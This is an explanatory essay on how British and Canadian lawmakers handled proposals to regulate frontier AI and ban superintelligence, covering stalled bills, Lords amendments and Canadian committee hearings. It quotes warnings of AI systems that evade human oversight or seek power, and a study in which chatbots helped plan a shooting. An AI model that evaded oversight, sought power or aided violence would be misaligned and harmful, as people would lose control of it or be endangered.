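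Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and repeated the promise after winning the election. The House of Lords Library traces what followed. In March 2025 a minister said the government was still refining its proposals. In June the *Guardian* reported that ministers had given up on a short bill in favour of a comprehensive one in the next session. In December the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said she was thinking about specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill".

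British ministers dropped a narrow bill in favour of a broader one, then lost interest in that bill because of its breadth. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that they were delaying legislation partly to align with the Trump administration. That month they changed the name of their testing body from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and, like the United States, declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

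Personnel changes probably didn't help. By July 2026 Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose government had disbanded the technology department. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (2026) covers the urgent question this prompted. When a peer asked about AI legislation that month, the minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

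### MI5 and the superintelligence debates

Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of the security service MI5, used his annual threat speech in October 2025 to warn of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He mentioned the risk of "hype and scaremongering" and said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", but thought it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. A security chief has little obvious reason to promote AI companies, but McCallum presented loss of control as a future threat for his staff to think about and did not estimate how likely it was.

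Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, quoted McCallum's warning in his question to the government on 8 January 2026. He opened the debate by calling superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Peers raised the subject again later that month. The government answered that people still debate what superintelligence means and whether anyone can achieve it, and that the AI Security Institute is helping to identify emerging risks (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reports that it also invited Roman Yampolskiy to give evidence, and introduced him with Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could supersede humans.

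With no AI bill to amend, supporters tried to attach their proposals to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI's founder, writing as Andrea (2026), says one supporter had submitted an amendment by March describing superintelligent AI as able to "escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed giving ministers emergency powers over data centres and AI models. UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* shows that the Commons had not considered his proposal by 3 June. By August the bill was in the Lords, where Baroness Kidron, an online-safety campaigner, had submitted a more modest amendment. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) describes its purpose as finding out whether the bill covered chatbots.

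Kidron had much more success when she warned of a present danger. In March 2026 peers voted 203 to 148, against the government's wishes, to make it a crime to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or gives advice on it, according to de Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote*. She could point to a recent study in which eight of ten chatbots would help someone plan a shooting. "This is not a description of a dystopian future," she told the House. Peers were willing to vote against ministers on AI when the harm was already visible, although a vote in the Lords isn't final.

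In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). ControlAI's milder statement had more signatures, so fewer lawmakers seem willing to endorse the strongest measure.

### Canada's hearings

In late 2023, a Canadian House of Commons committee was studying Bill C-27, which combined privacy law with rules for high-impact AI systems. Jérémie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI risks, described systems that might seek power and suggested banning some kinds until scientists could predict what they would do. Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal MP, said he felt he was in "a horror movie, a sci-fi novel or some intersection of those", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #101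 for Industry, Science and Technology*. But he added that he didn't want to take the warning lightly, and asked how a legal system built on foreseeable consequences could deal with something more intelligent than people.

Bill C-27 died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament. The next government appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said in an early speech that the country would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation".

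Parliament's ethics committee nevertheless began a study of AI that autumn, and it called many of the best-known advocates:

- **26 November 2025:** Malo Bourgon of MIRI.
- **1 December 2025:** Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, both with ties to ControlAI.
- **26 January 2026:** Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada, whose appearance opens the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2026) for that day, along with ControlAI's Andrea Miotti and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, whom openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #24 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* also lists.
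- **2 February 2026:** Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and the researcher David Krueger, according to openparliament.ca.

ControlAI says its work led to these hearings. Luc Thériault, the Bloc Québécois MP who proposed the study, told the committee that a statement by leading scientists "blew me away". He called it the "Statement on Superintelligence", but he quoted the 2023 extinction statement. Both accounts may be true, because ControlAI used the extinction statement in its British briefings.

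The advocates asked for more than a committee could deliver. Leahy wanted Canada to recognise superintelligence as an extinction risk, forbid its development in Canada and start negotiating an international ban. Bourgon wanted legislators to summon the heads of the AI companies to testify under oath.

Thériault asked Bourgon whether the scientists giving these warnings were "alarmists", and Bourgon said no. Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative, divided people into doomers, realists and enthusiasts, put Bourgon in the first group, and recalled predictions that travelling at 100 km an hour in a car would kill people. Bourgon granted that many past warnings about technology had been wrong, but replied that nuclear weapons had turned out to be real. Guilmain, the lawyer, said he couldn't define superintelligence and questioned a moratorium on something nobody could define. He said that passing new laws,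 like eating Nutella, is pleasant, and that it lets legislators feel they have done something.

Members at the December hearing mostly doubted the proposed remedy (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2025). Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, found the testimony "very disturbing". Abdelhaq Sari, also a Liberal, agreed about the risk but doubted that countries racing one another would reach an agreement. The Conservative Michael Barrett asked what would happen if Russia or China stayed out. Alfour answered that nobody could control a superintelligence, so every country would lose no matter who built it. His answer helps explain why a country would want a treaty, but not how to detect a country that violates it.

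Solomon appeared on 5 February, after ten requests by Thériault's count. The House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2026) records him saying that the government's job was "not to be cheerleaders or doomsayers". He said Canada's leading AI scientists disagreed: Hinton and Bengio were worried, while Rich Sutton in Alberta had "a slightly different view". Thériault replied that they disagreed about the timing, not about whether there was a risk. When Thériault asked whether Solomon favoured a pause, the chair requested an answer of about one word. Solomon instead talked about the $50 million given to Canada's AI safety institute.

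Other committees heard similar warnings. According to the Senate of Canada, Leahy told one of its committees about risks "up to and including human extinction". ControlAI says it gave evidence to the Senate's human rights committee, but the summary of the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* begins with jobs, inequality and workplace surveillance. In March the law professor Michael Geist appeared beside Bengio and warned against the urge to "do something" quickly. In *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities* (2026), he calls C-27 a rushed bill that largely copied the EU, and recommends an AI transparency law instead.

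Some Canadian lawmakers have signed a version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* that calls for an international ban, going further than the group's British supporters. Canada's government prefers international supervision. In September 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed a "technology stability board" modelled on the body that monitors global finance, and Solomon said it would check models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Carney also joined the leaders of 19 other countries in asking UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and verify compliance. But when reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was leading these efforts, he pointed to planned domestic rules on chatbots, according to Karadeglija (2026) in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. By December MPs of several parties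 were interested in a permanent committee on AI, according to Legree (2026) in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda*.

### Ridicule, industry pressure or institutional habit

Ridicule explains little of the delay in these cases. Sunak, McCallum and Solomon all acknowledged the danger in some form, but their governments still passed no law on it. A government that has already said people could lose control of AI can't be waiting for the idea to become respectable. The fear of sounding foolish had not gone away, since McCallum and Kidron both took care to say they weren't describing fiction, and it may have kept other politicians quiet.

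Industry pressure is best documented in the EU, where requests can be compared with results. It explains changes to the EU's law, which still passed. In Britain and Canada, the published record contains few requests tied to particular decisions. Governments may also share an industry's interests without being lobbied, since ministers who have funded a national champion have their own reason to dislike rules that might slow it down. Canada gave the AI company Cohere $240 million for computing capacity, and Solomon told the ethics committee he was "very proud" of it. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, later sat on a panel with him and accused the big American labs of seeking regulatory capture. Gomez also dismissed numerical estimates of extinction risk as a "gut vibe check".

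Institutional habit explains more of the difference, particularly whether legislators already had a suitable bill. The EU was halfway through a large AI law when ChatGPT appeared, so its negotiators only had to add a chapter. Canada also had a bill, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended. Britain had chosen in 2023 to leave AI to existing regulators, and campaigners there were left seeking amendments to a cybersecurity bill. California's SB 53 fits the pattern because it also grew out of an existing bill.

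Market size would also explain the three outcomes. AI companies can't easily give up 450 million European customers, and a smaller country has less power over them. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes an unnamed policy adviser who said that if Carney called for a pause, "nothing would happen". South Korea suggests that size isn't the whole explanation, because its economy is smaller than Britain's and it passed an AI law in December 2024 with safety duties for the largest models.

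The three governments also did not decide independently. Canada's bill borrowed from the EU's, the EU borrowed wording from Bletchley, ControlAI campaigned in both London and Ottawa, and all three governments watched Washington. The private record is also missing, including what ministers told companies and each other. People such as Geist and Guilmain would object to treating the delay as a failure that needs explaining, because they think legislators write better laws when they wait.
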